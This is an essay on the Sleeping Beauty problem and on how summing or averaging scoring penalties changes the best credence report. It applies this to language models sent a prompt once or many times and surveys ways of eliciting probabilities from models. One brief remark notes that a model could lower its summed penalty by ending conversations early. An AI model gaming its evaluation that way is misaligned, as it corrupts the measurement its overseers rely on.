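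Medical statisticians face the same choice of weights when they test a treatment on whole hospitals or schools. Kahan, Bretz and colleagues (2026), in *CRT-Estimands Framework*, give a made-up example with two clusters of 10 people, in which the treatment effect is 5, and two clusters of 100, in which it is 1. The average effect is 1.4 if every person counts equally and 3 if every cluster does. Statisticians call this "informative cluster size", because a cluster's size carries information about the result. In Beauty's case each course of events is a cluster, and its size reveals how the coin landed. Kahan and colleagues let researchers choose the weighting but ask them to state which one they mean.

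### What day it is

The formula applies unchanged to self-locating propositions. For "it is Monday", fᵢ is 1 on heads, because the only waking is on Monday, and 1/2 on tails. Summing gives (½ × 1 × 1 + ½ × 2 × ½)/(3/2) = 2/3. Averaging gives ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 3/4. The table gives the best report for each of the three situations.

| Scoring | Heads and Monday | Tails and Monday | Tails and Tuesday |
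|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Averaged | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Summing the scores gives each waking the full probability of the coin result that leads to it, and these weights are then scaled to add up to 1. Averaging the scores splits the ½ for tails between its two wakings. *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality* (Schwarz, 2025) reaches the same figures as averaging by scoring all of Beauty's credences together.

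Suppose now that the researchers tell Beauty the day as soon as she wakes, then ask for her credence in heads. On Tuesday the best report is 0. For Monday, Kierland and Monton score only that day's report. Beauty makes one such report whether the coin lands heads or tails, so both methods give 1/2.

Schwarz also uses averaging but gets 2/3, because he keeps the Tuesday waking in the average. If Beauty reports q on Monday and 0 on Tuesday, her expected average Brier penalty is

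½(1 − q)² + ½ × (q² + 0)/2.

The expected penalty is lowest at q = 2/3, where it is 1/6. A report of 1/2 would raise it to 3/16. On tails, averaging in the perfect Tuesday report halves the penalty for a mistake on Monday, so the best Monday report leans towards heads. With summed scoring, the Tuesday report adds zero to the total, so the best Monday report is still 1/2.

An evaluator who averages therefore also has to say which reports belong in each average. Kierland and Monton's version with pyjamas makes this clearer. Beauty wears blue on one of the two days and red on the other, and either order is equally likely. She sees the colour when she wakes, but it tells her nothing about the day. Suppose that she is wearing blue. Summing still gives 1/3 for heads, and averaging over all the wakings in a course of events still gives 1/2. But if the evaluator averages only the reports that she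 gives in blue pyjamas, the answer is 1/3. After tails there is always exactly one such report, and after heads there is one only half of the time. The weights are then 1/4 for heads and 1/2 for tails. (The evaluator has to leave out the remaining quarter, in which she never wakes in blue, because there is nothing to average.)

### Repeated experiments

De Bona repeats the single-toss experiment N times in successive weeks, with a new toss each week, and Beauty can't tell which week it is. The proposition is now "the coin landed heads in this experiment", which is self-locating because it can be true in one week and false in another.

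There are three natural ways to combine the penalties. Summing them all gives 1/3 for every N, because each week adds the same expected amount. Averaging within each week and then adding the weekly averages gives 1/2 for every N, for the same reason. The third method is to take one average over all the wakings in the series.

Let T be the number of tails. There are N − T wakings after heads and 2T after tails, or N + T in all, so the proposition is true at a fraction (N − T)/(N + T) of them. Since each possible series has a weight of 1, the best report is the expected value of that fraction.

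With two tosses there are four equally likely sequences. After two heads the fraction is 1, after one head and one tail it is 1/3, and after two tails it is 0. The best report is

¼ × 1 + ½ × 1/3 + ¼ × 0 = 5/12.

With three tosses, the fractions for zero, one, two and three tails are 1, 1/2, 1/5 and 0, and their probabilities are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The best report is 0.125 + 0.1875 + 0.075 = 0.3875. The table shows how it falls towards 1/3.

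| Number of experiments | Sum of all penalties | Sum of weekly averages | One average over all wakings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.417 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.388 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.349 |
| Limit | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.333 |

For large N the last column is about 1/3 + 4/(27N), so after a hundred experiments it is within 0.002 of 1/3. This happens because the share of tails gets close to one half as the tosses accumulate. The total number of wakings is then almost the same in every likely series, so dividing by it has almost no effect on which report is best.

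Bostrom had already obtained 5/12 for two experiments without using a scoring rule. He gave each of the four sequences a probability of 1/4 and divided it equally among the wakings in that sequence. Two heads give two wakings with probability 1/8 each. A head and a tail, in either order, give three wakings with probability 1/12 each, and one of the three follows heads. The probabilities of the wakings that follow heads add up to 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 5/12.

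He also describes a case without a coin, where Beauty lives for 3,000 weeks and wakes once in each odd-numbered week and twice in each even-numbered week. Of her 4,500 wakings, 1,500 fall in odd-numbered weeks, so a single average over all wakings gives 1/3 for "this is an odd-numbered week". Averaging within each week first would still give 1/2.

### One prompt sent once or ten times

A language model can be in Beauty's position without any drug, because it has no memory of earlier conversations. Suppose an evaluator tosses a fair coin. On heads she sends a prompt once, and on tails she sends it ten times, each time in a new conversation. In the prompt, she explains this procedure and asks for the probability that she is sending it only once. All the copies of the model receive the same text.

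Summed scoring gives heads a weight of 1 and tails a weight of 10. The best report for "sent once" is

(½ × 1)/(½ × 1 + ½ × 10) = 1/11,

or about 0.09. Averaged scoring gives both results a weight of 1, so the best report is 1/2. The penalties are much further apart than they were for Beauty.

| Report for "sent once" | Expected summed Brier penalty | Expected averaged Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
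| 1/11 | 0.455 | 0.417 |
| 1/2 | 1.375 | 0.250 |

Sending the prompt more often on tails lowers the summed answer but does not affect the averaged one. In Bostrom's extreme version, tails adds a million extra wakings, and summing gives 1/1,000,002 for heads. Running the ten copies one after another or all at once makes no difference. Kierland and Monton point out that the calculation stays the same if tails creates a duplicate of Beauty instead of waking her twice.

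The evaluator could instead ask, "Is this the first time this prompt has been sent?" There are eleven possible sendings, one on heads and ten on tails. Summing the scores gives each sending a weight of 1/11, so the best report is 2/11, or about 0.18. Averaging them gives the single sending on heads a weight of 1/2 and each sending on tails 1/20, so the best report is 11/20, or 0.55.

Numbering the prompts removes the uncertainty about position, but averaging can still shift the best report. Suppose the text says "this is the first sending", and the model correctly reports 0 for "sent once" whenever it sees a higher number. The best report on the first sending is 1/2 if the evaluator sums the scores or averages only first sendings. If she averages over all ten sendings on tails, the first one counts for only a tenth of the score, and the best report rises to 10/11. The same effect produced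 2/3 for Beauty on Monday.

An evaluator would normally repeat the whole procedure many times, so De Bona's third method matters in practice. It amounts to averaging all the penalties in the log. With H heads and T tails, the log contains H + 10T reports, and "sent once" is true for H of them. The best report is the expected value of H/(H + 10T).

| Number of coin tosses | Best report for "sent once" under one average over the log |
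|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.295 |
| 3 | 0.205 |
| 10 | 0.108 |
| Limit | 0.091 |

After 1,000 tosses, the log contains about 5,500 reports, of which about 500 come from tosses that landed heads. A model that always reports a probability of 1/11 for heads will get nearly the best possible mean score over all the reports. If the evaluator instead averages the penalties within each toss and then averages the 1,000 results, the best report is 1/2. The code for these two methods might differ by a single line, and any program that trains a model on its score has to use one of them.

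Calibration checks also depend on whether we count every report or count each toss once. If we count every report, "sent once" is true about 9% of the time, so a constant report of 1/11 looks well calibrated and a constant report of 1/2 looks far too high. If we count each toss once, "sent once" is true about half of the time, so 1/2 looks well calibrated and 1/11 looks far too low.

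## Whether to sum or average the scores

When an evaluator sends a prompt once after heads and ten times after tails, summing the penalties makes 1/11 the best report for "sent once", while averaging them makes it 1/2. The scoring rule doesn't determine which method to use, so the evaluator needs some other reason to choose. Philosophers have mostly looked for that reason in what Sleeping Beauty ought to believe. On that approach, an evaluator who wants rational credences should sum if a rational Beauty would give heads a credence of 1/3, and average if she would give it 1/2.

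The table lists the three main positions. They also differ on what Beauty should believe after the researchers tell her it is Monday.

| Position | Heads, on waking | Heads, on learning it is Monday | Matching way to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 | Sum all the penalties |
| Lewisian halfer (after David Lewis) | 1/2 | 2/3 | Average over every waking in a course of events |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | Average only over wakings that Beauty cannot tell apart |

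### Whose mistakes count

Kierland and Monton think Beauty may rationally try to keep either her total or her average inaccuracy low. They are stricter when the second reporter is another person. Suppose that after tails the researchers let Beauty go on Monday and wake a perfect duplicate of her on Tuesday. In *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, Builes sets out the reason for halfing here, which is that whoever wakes wants to limit her own inaccuracy and gives only one report however the coin landed. Her own total is (1 − q)² after heads and q² after tails, so the best report is 1/2 even if she sums.

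On this view, the answer for a language model depends on whether ten copies are one speaker or ten. The answer is 1/2 if each response is a separate speaker, but either aim is permissible if the whole model is the speaker.

Builes thinks a credence about a coin should not depend on views about personal identity. In one of his cases, a surgeon replaces part of Beauty's body overnight if the coin lands tails, and she gives a credence of 1/2 to still being the same person on Tuesday. Builes averages the answers for the two possibilities, 1/3 if she is the same person and 1/2 if she is not, and gets a credence of 5/12 in heads. Minimizing her expected total score directly gives 2/5. Either way, reading about personal identity could change her credence about a fair coin.

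Builes proposes instead that rationality applies to single moments. What a person should believe now does not depend on what she believes at other times, and her beliefs at other times matter no more to her than other people's do. On this view, Beauty should care only about the accuracy of her present credence. Since she doesn't know which waking is the present one, she should average the accuracy over the wakings it might be. Builes compares her to a selfish person who must choose between two worlds without knowing who she will be in either. One world has three people with welfare levels of 10, 20 and 30, and the other has two people with 25 each. She prefers the second because its average is higher, although the first has the higher total.

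A thirder can accept this goal and still reject the result. Builes gives heads and tails a weight of 1/2 each before averaging over the wakings within each. A thirder gives each of the three wakings a credence of 1/3, so her expected penalty for the present moment is (1/3)(1 − q)² + (2/3)q², which is lowest at q = 1/3. So caring only about the present moment doesn't determine how likely each moment is to be the present one.

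### Planning on Sunday

Schwarz starts from Sunday evening. He asks which credences Beauty should plan to wake up with if she wants them to be accurate when she has them. Her next waking is certain to be on Monday. If only that waking counts, her expected penalty is

½ × (penalty on heads and Monday) + ½ × (penalty on tails and Monday).

Under a strictly proper rule, the best plan gives a credence of 1/2 to each of these two situations and none to Tuesday. Beauty would then wake up certain that it is Monday. After tails, she would wake in the same state on Tuesday and be wrong.

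Schwarz considers a simpler case in which Beauty already knows that the coin landed tails. If she is certain on both days that it is Monday, her Brier penalties are 0 and 1. If she gives Monday a credence of 1/2, each penalty is 1/4, so the total falls from 1 to 1/2. He concludes that when one plan determines her beliefs at two wakings, both should count equally. The same applies to a language model, because a developer who scored only the first response to each prompt would reward the model for always being certain that its response was the first.

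Schwarz argues that the right plan cannot depend on how the coin landed. If it could, the right plan after heads would be to wake up certain of heads. Schwarz gives this reply to the objection that, after heads, Beauty could safely be certain that it is Monday because nobody interferes with her memory.

To choose between summing and averaging, he uses a story about teleportation. Fred lives on a planet called Sunday, which has two moons, Monday and Tuesday. While he sleeps, a machine scans and destroys his body and builds a copy on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, it builds another on Tuesday. If Fred sums, he should plan to wake up with a credence of 2/3 in tails, although he will learn nothing unexpected. This violates Reflection, the principle that a person's credence today should equal the credence she expects to have tomorrow. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics,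 people constantly split, so summing would also make someone who is undecided about that interpretation grow more confident in it without any relevant evidence.

Schwarz also objects that summing can make it better to be one person with inaccurate beliefs than many people with accurate ones, because each extra person adds a penalty. This does not affect the best report when the coin fixes the number of reports, but it would matter for a model that could lower its total penalty by ending a conversation early.

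Fred's case is a weaker guide to Beauty's than it first appears, because after heads Beauty still exists on Tuesday, asleep, whereas nobody exists on Fred's second moon. Schwarz suggests that this difference affects their evidence. When Beauty wakes, what she knows about the experiment supports four combinations equally: heads or tails, on Monday or Tuesday. Being awake rules out heads on Tuesday and leaves the other three equally supported. So Schwarz agrees with the thirders that Beauty's evidence supports heads to degree 1/3, while Fred's arguably supports it to degree 1/2.

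Schwarz nonetheless recommends that Beauty have a credence of 1/2. In his view, rational belief depends on earlier beliefs as well as present evidence, and the best update from her Sunday credence leaves it at 1/2. A copy of a language model that starts a new conversation has no such earlier credence of its own. Schwarz's account therefore gives a reason for 1/3 to an evaluator who wants to know how well the copy weighs the evidence in its prompt, but a reason for 1/2 to a developer who treats training like Beauty's Sunday, as the time to fix one plan for all later conversations.

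### Learning that it is Monday

If Beauty averages her scores over every waking, her credence in heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday, because ruling out Tuesday leaves heads twice as likely as tails (1/2 to 1/4).

Many philosophers find this hard to accept. The researchers don't need the result of the toss until Monday night, so they could wait until then to toss the coin. On Monday, Beauty would then be 2/3 confident that a fair coin nobody has tossed yet will land heads. *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer, 2015) also cites an argument by Kai Draper and Joel Pust that she could be led into a sure loss. For example, on Sunday she would regard as fair a bet that wins $10 on tails and loses $10 on heads. On Monday, with a credence of 2/3 in heads, she would accept another that wins $7 on heads and loses $13 on tails, so she would lose $3 in total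 however the coin lands.

Schwarz accepts 2/3, but Ackermans shows that Schwarz's averaging method has stranger results. Under this method, Beauty's credence on Monday depends on what she will remember on Wednesday, when the experiment is over. In Schwarz's version, the researchers erase her memory on Monday night only after tails, whereas in Lewis's they erase it however the coin lands. In Lewis's version, then, after heads she wakes on Wednesday remembering nothing since Sunday, so her Wednesday beliefs also come directly from her Sunday plan and enter the average. She knows that it is Wednesday and makes no mistake, which halves the penalty for a mistake on Monday after heads. The best credence in heads on Monday is therefore 1/3, compared with 1/2 in Schwarz's version. In Elga's version, the drug also erases the Tuesday waking, and the best credence is 3/7.

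In a more extreme case, Beauty wakes on a million days after tails. She learns the date at once on every day except the first two, which look exactly like Monday after heads. Averaging dilutes any mistake on those two days with 999,998 perfect reports, so when she doesn't know the date she should be 99.9998% confident of heads.

Ackermans suggests that halfers average only over wakings that Beauty can't tell apart, then add up the results for the different groups. This restores 1/2 in all of these cases. But he also points out that Beauty knows on Sunday that she will later learn that it is Monday and update on it. If she gives her credences after that update the same weight as those on waking, the best credence in heads on waking is about 0.42 under the Brier score, so a planner who cares about all of her future accuracy is no longer a halfer.

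### Arguments for one third

The argument for 1/3 that persuaded most thirders does not mention scoring. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, sets out Elga's version in three steps:

1. Tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday feel the same to Beauty and belong to the same course of events, so she should give them equal credence.
2. If she learned that it was Monday, she should give heads and tails equal credence, because the coin is fair and the researchers may not have tossed it yet.
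3. Learning that it is Monday only rules out Tuesday. Heads-and-Monday and tails-and-Monday must therefore have had equal credence before she learned it.

All three situations are then equally likely, so each gets a credence of 1/3. Lewisian halfers reject the second step. Double halfers accept it but reject the third, because they think learning what day it is does not work like learning an ordinary fact.

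Ackermans's new argument avoids the second step. He supposes that Beauty has a lucid dream early on both Monday and Tuesday, whether the coin lands heads or tails. While dreaming she has learned nothing about the coin, so her credence in heads is still 1/2. Some of that credence must go to heads-and-Tuesday, since for all she knows it is Tuesday and the researchers will let her sleep. Her credence in heads-and-Monday, x, is therefore less than 1/2. When the researchers wake her, she rules out heads-and-Tuesday, and her credence in heads becomes x/(x + 1/2), which is also less than 1/2. If she gave each of the four combinations of coin result and day a credence of 1/4 in the dream, her new credence in heads is 1/3.

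A halfer could reply that the original Beauty does not dream. Ackermans answers that she could still work out what she would have believed if she had dreamed, and that a halfer needs to explain why the dream should matter. The argument doesn't apply to Schwarz's version of the experiment, where Beauty keeps her memory after heads and so would know in her dream that it was not Tuesday after heads. It also doesn't affect double halfers, since they do not update in the ordinary way on waking.

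Conitzer's example challenges the double halfers. Researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday. Beauty wakes on Monday, when they show her the first coin, and on Tuesday, when they show her the second. She can't tell the coins apart. If she sees heads, her credence that the two coins match should surely be 1/2, because the tosses are independent.

The usual rule for double halfers, which Briggs calls the Halfer Rule, gives a different answer. Under this rule, Beauty should rule out the courses of events that conflict with what she sees and keep the relative probabilities of the rest. Seeing heads rules out only tails–tails. Heads–heads, heads–tails and tails–heads remain equally likely, and the coins match in just one of them, so her credence that they match is 1/3. It is also 1/3 if she sees tails. On Sunday she would therefore know that her credence would fall from 1/2 to 1/3 whatever she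 saw. If the researchers then told her the day, it would return to 1/2.

The same failure affects Ackermans's repaired average. After heads–heads, Beauty gives two reports on seeing heads, and averaging them counts the pair as one. After heads–tails or tails–heads, she gives a single such report, which also counts as one. The three outcomes therefore have equal weight, so the best report for a match is 1/3. The table compares the best reports under the three methods.

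| Case and proposition | Sum | Average over all wakings | Average within look-alike groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem: heads | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Beauty learns on waking that it is Monday: heads | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| A million wakings after tails: heads, when she does not know the date | 1/3 | 0.999998 | 1/2 |
| Two coins: they match, when she sees heads | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Averaging over all wakings avoids the two-coin problem, but the result still depends on events that Beauty knows are not happening now. Conitzer changes the experiment so that Beauty sleeps through any day whose coin landed tails. She sees the same thing on a heads day as before, but averaging over all her wakings now gives a credence of 1/3 that the coins match, instead of 1/2. An evaluator who averages this way could change the best answer to one prompt by adding different prompts to the same run.

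Averaging within groups is sensitive to irrelevant details, as in the coloured pyjamas example. Briggs gets the same effect by having Beauty toss a coin ten times whenever she wakes. The sequences almost certainly differ between the two days, so the Halfer Rule gives a credence in heads close to 1/3. Similarly, if an evaluator's software puts a random request number in every prompt, no two inputs are identical, and averaging within groups of identical inputs becomes practically the same as summing.

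### Whether betting settles it

Bets seem to offer a way to test the credences. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock devised one against halfers. On Sunday a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. Each time she wakes, he offers one that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. If she accepts every bet, she loses $5 overall if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, she wins $15 but loses $10 at each of her two awakenings, so she again loses $5.

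Briggs shows that a halfer's response depends on her decision theory. In causal decision theory, a person evaluates an act by what it would cause. A causal halfer considers only the current bet and sees equal chances of winning and losing $10, so she would accept if offered a tiny bonus. In evidential decision theory, a person evaluates an act by what she should expect given that she does it. An evidential halfer realizes that if she accepts now, she almost certainly accepts at the other tails waking too. Her expected result is ½ × $10 − ½ × $20, a loss of $5, so she refuses.

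A causal thirder also refuses, because she gives tails a credence of 2/3. In this problem she accepts exactly the same bets as the evidential halfer. The thirder counts the second tails waking in her credence, while the halfer counts it in her winnings. An evidential thirder counts it in both, and Briggs constructs a different Dutch book against her.

Briggs draws the same distinction for scores. Beauty's mistake at one waking does not cause her mistake at another, so a causal decision theorist should count each mistake in full and sum the scores. An evidential decision theorist treats a mistake now as decisive evidence of the same mistake at every waking that looks the same. Summing would give these extra wakings too much weight, so she should average the scores. The evaluator's choice would then depend on the older, unresolved dispute between causal and evidential decision theory.

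*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) shows that combining halfing with evidential decision theory also fails when the wakings look different. Beauty always wakes twice. One coin makes Monday's room white or black, and another makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. On waking in a white room, both halfers and thirders should be 2/3 confident that the second coin landed on "opposite". In every white or black room, a bookmaker offers a bet that wins 9 if it did and loses 24 if it landed on "grey". A causal reasoner expects to lose 2 and refuses. An evidential reasoner assumes that she would do the same in a black room, so she counts the 9 twice and expects to gain 4. If she has also accepted a favourable bet on Sunday that wins 22 on "grey" and loses 20 on "opposite", she loses 2 in total however the coins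 land. Prompts that differ only in irrelevant wording put a language model in a similar position, since its answer to one is good evidence of its answer to the other.

Conitzer (2015) proves a more general result in favour of 1/3 in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* He shows that a causal thirder always maximizes her expected total in "additive" games, where each choice adds its own amount to the final payout and does not affect later wakings. He also gives an additive game in which a causal halfer does not. In that game, Beauty gets 3 for pressing Left after heads, or 2 for each time she presses Right after tails. A halfer compares ½ × 3 with ½ × 2 and presses Left, but over the whole experiment Left has an expected payout of 1.5 and Right has one of 2.

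Conitzer does not think this settles what Beauty should believe, because a false belief can also pay better. In another game, Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice and $100 if three times. If she assumes that her other two choices match each other, pressing Right now always gains $100. She therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, although pressing Left every time would have paid $200. In a further version, a coin selects this game with a probability of 99%, and otherwise selects one that pays $100 for each press of Left. With the correct credences, Beauty still presses Right and can expect $99, but if she has the probabilities backwards, she presses Left and can expect $201.

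### Choosing goals instead of credences

Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory dispenses with self-locating probabilities. Beauty keeps the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2, treats her choice as settling what happens at every identical waking, and asks which choice best serves her goals. Suppose that each time she wakes she can buy a coupon for x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about her total winnings, the expected gain is

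½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x = 1 − (3/2)x,

so she should pay up to £2/3. If she cares about the average result per waking, it is ½(1 − x) − ½x, and she should pay up to £1/2. Thirders and halfers would offer the same two prices, but here the difference comes from what she values.

The growth-rate argument in *Sleeping Kelly Is a Thirder* (2025) picks one goal. It applies the Kelly criterion, a rule for betting so that wealth grows as fast as possible over time. Suppose that at each waking Beauty stakes all her money, a fraction q on heads and the rest on tails, and the winning part doubles. Heads multiplies her wealth by 2q, and tails multiplies it by 2(1 − q) twice. Her expected growth, measured by logarithms, is

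½ ln(2q) + ½ × 2 ln(2(1 − q)),

which is highest at q = 1/3. Apart from a constant, this is the summed log score with its sign reversed. The result depends on the second tails bet using the money left from the first. If the bookmaker settled only one of the two tails bets, the best fraction would be 1/2.

In *Against Self-Location*, Emily Adlam goes further and argues that purely self-locating credences only encode practical goals. These are credences about one's position when everything else about the world is settled, such as how Beauty divides her credence between Monday and Tuesday if she already knows the coin landed tails. Adlam holds that rationality requires no particular rule for assigning them, not even the rule of treating indistinguishable positions as equally likely.

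The best reply is one of Conitzer's examples. He imagines a Beauty who always wakes on both days, gets chocolate only on Tuesday and cares about nothing beyond the next few minutes. She will hope that it is Tuesday. Her goal is settled, but she still doesn't know which day it is, and she would need a credence about that to decide what to give up for a share of today's chocolate. So the credence can't just be the goal under another name. Adlam can answer that nothing obliges Beauty to make it 1/2, and the example doesn't show otherwise. But it does show that choosing a goal leaves open a question about the day, which a score can answer only after someone has decided how much each waking counts.

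### Weights for a stated purpose

For many practical purposes, an evaluator can choose the weight by asking how often a mistake causes a loss. In the earlier example, she sends the prompt once after heads and ten times after tails. Suppose each copy of the model must decide whether to act as if she sent it once. Doing so after tails causes a loss of 0.3, and failing to do so after heads causes a loss of 0.7, so a copy should act this way if its credence in "sent once" is above 0.3.

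If each copy's action incurs its own loss, acting has an expected loss of ½ × 10 × 0.3 = 1.5, and not acting has an expected loss of ½ × 0.7 = 0.35. The copies should not act, which is also the better choice given a credence of 1/11. The evaluator should therefore sum the scores, as Conitzer's result for additive games would suggest. If the operator instead collects the copies' identical answers and takes one action per toss, acting has an expected loss of only 0.15, while the expected loss from not acting is still 0.35. The copies should then act, which is the better choice given a credence of 1/2, and the evaluator should average the scores within each toss.

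An evaluator who wants to predict how often "sent once" is true across responses in a log should sum the scores. If she wants the model's answer to agree with a forecast made before the toss, Schwarz's argument supports averaging, but she then has to list which responses belong in each average. Kierland and Monton would let her use either method if she regards the copies as one reporter. On Builes's view, whether the copies count as one reporter should make no difference, and she should average over the responses that the model cannot tell apart.

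Testing whether a model has the *rational* credence is harder, because a model that reports 1/11 and one that reports 1/2 may both be reasoning well from different premises. The evaluator can avoid this problem by sending the prompt equally often after heads and tails, so that summing and averaging both give 1/2. If the numbers of prompts have to differ, she should state the weighting in the prompt. Otherwise, a wrong answer may only show that the model guessed a different weighting.

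## Ways of getting a probability from a language model

An evaluator can ask a model for a probability directly, or derive one from the model's output probabilities, its repeated answers, its internal activations, its choices or its answers to some other question. These methods often give different numbers for the same context. Most experiments comparing them use questions about general knowledge, medical cases or future events, so we can learn from them how the methods behave but not how well models can judge their own place in the world.

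### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to put the question at the end of the input, ask for a probability from 0 to 100 in a fixed format, and divide the reply by 100. This works with any model that returns text. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), for example, asks for an answer and a probability on a scale where 100 means certainty and 25 means a guess among four options.

For a self-locating question, the evaluator should ask for the probability that the proposition is true, not for the model's confidence in its answer. A model that answers "no" to "Is it now 2026?" with 90% confidence gives "yes" a probability of 0.1. If it is not 2026, the correct Brier penalty is 0.01, but a program that mistakenly records 0.9 as the probability of "yes" will compute a penalty of 0.81.

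She also needs a rule for replies without a number, such as "I can't know today's date". *ConfidenceBench* scores a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would give an unfair advantage to models that refuse the hardest questions. The equivalent for a yes-or-no question is a probability of 0.5, which has a penalty of 0.25 whichever answer is correct.

Stated probabilities can depend heavily on the response scale. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 questions each. On a scale of 0 to 100, the models gave at least 90 in 13,121 of the 15,000 replies. The models also rated their confidence with one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", but these ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with the numerical ones (1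 would mean that both put the questions in the same order). The largest model has 7 billion parameters, so frontier models may well be more stable.

The confidence a model states may not be a copy of any probability inside it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) contrasts two accounts, in which the model either reads off the probabilities of its answer's tokens or evaluates how well the answer fits the question. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that the first account is incomplete, because activations near the answer explain some of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities do not.

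### Reading the probability of "yes"

A model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The evaluator can ask for a one-word answer and read these probabilities at the point where the answer begins. The evaluator then adds up the probabilities for the different spellings of each word and divides the total for "yes" by the combined total for "yes" and "no". If "Yes" and "yes" have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.06, and "No" and "no" have 0.50 and 0.04, the result is 0.36/0.90 = 0.40. The remaining 0.10 belongs to other openings, such as "I" or "As". If these openings have most of the probability, the ratio is based on answers that the model would rarely give.

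This method needs token probabilities, which many interfaces do not return. In Ackerman's tests (*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, 2025), GPT-5 and all five Claude models returned none. Other interfaces list only the most likely tokens. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) requested the top 20. Such a list gives only an upper limit on the probability of a word outside it.

The result is the chance that the model writes "yes" next, which also depends on its habits, and a tendency to agree with users raises it, for example. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, found that models favoured the first of several lettered options even when the text called them equally likely. An evaluator can offset some of these effects by asking for "yes or no" in half the prompts and "no or yes" in the rest.

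The probability also depends on where in the response it is read. If a model reasons before it answers, the reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time the model reaches "yes" or "no", and the probability is close to 0 or 1. The evaluator then has to average over several runs of reasoning. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) audited earlier comparisons of token and stated confidence and found one that did not specify the prompt or position used for its token score.

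High token probabilities do not guarantee accuracy. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2024) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo on one set of questions about causes and another about logic. In three of the four combinations of model and question set, the median probability of the chosen answer was above 0.995, but only about two-thirds of the answers were right.

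### Counting yes-or-no answers

An evaluator without access to token probabilities can ask the same yes-or-no question many times and use the share of "yes" answers as the probability. *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) describes this procedure for any fixed list of labels. The evaluator must leave some randomness in the sampling, or almost every answer will be the same. She should also vary the wording, because repeating one wording repeats its bias.

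Even a large number of samples may not reveal a model's credence. Suppose a model is asked whether it is 2026, has a credence of 0.8 that it is, and always gives the likelier answer. It will say "yes" every time, so the share of "yes" answers will be 1. For the share to be 0.8, the model would have to say "yes" at random in 80% of its replies, which would lower its expected accuracy from 80% to 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. Training a model to answer correctly therefore discourages it from saying "yes" in proportion to its credence.

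A small number of samples also makes the Brier score worse. Let p now be the model's chance of saying "yes", and let s be the share of "yes" in K independent answers. The average of s is p, and its variance is p(1 − p)/K. For either label, the expected penalty is therefore

(p − label)² + p(1 − p)/K.

The first term is the penalty for reporting p exactly, and the second is the extra penalty for estimating p from K answers. With p = 0.2 and K = 5, the second term is 0.16/5 = 0.032.

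| Number of answers, K | Added penalty if p = 0.2 | Added penalty if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.008 | 0.0125 |
| 50 | 0.0032 | 0.005 |

In the earlier example, where 40 of 200 identical inputs were tests, a constant report of 0.2 scored 0.16. A model that says "yes" to 20% of requests would score 0.192 if its probability were estimated from five answers per context, and 0.32 if it were estimated from one. A model that states 0.2 in words would look better than this one only because its report has no sampling error.

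Subtracting s(1 − s)/(K − 1) from each penalty corrects the score. This amount varies between contexts, but its average is exactly p(1 − p)/K. The correction needs at least two answers.

The log score is harder to correct. With p = 0.2, all five answers are "no" about 33% of the time. The share of "yes" answers is then 0, and the penalty is infinite if the proposition is true. Adding one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no" changes the share from 0 to 1/7, which keeps the penalty finite but pulls every report towards 0.5.

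### Training a classifier on activations

Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. To get a probability from them, an evaluator collects contexts with known labels, records the activations at the last token of each context, and trains a simple classifier to predict the labels. This requires access to the model's weights but little compute. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained such a classifier on 10,000 examples in less than three minutes on an ordinary processor. Once trained, the classifier needs only one pass through the model per question, whereas sampling typically needs 10 to 20 answers.

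The classifier's output shows what someone with labelled examples can predict from the activations, which may be more than the model uses. In the version of the 200-context example where 40 inputs contain an odd phrase, a classifier could learn to give 0.8 when the phrase is present and 0.05 when it is not, even if the model always reported 0.2. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that labels bring in outside information, which makes it harder to interpret the output as the model's own belief.

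The classifier may also learn something that is obvious from the words alone. To check for this, Ghosh and colleagues trained one classifier on activations and another on word frequencies in the question, both to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. At the earliest layer where the activations were useful, the activation classifier did no better than the word-frequency classifier in 12 of 24 combinations of model and question set, including nine of the 11 that tested factual recall.

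### Offering bets and choices

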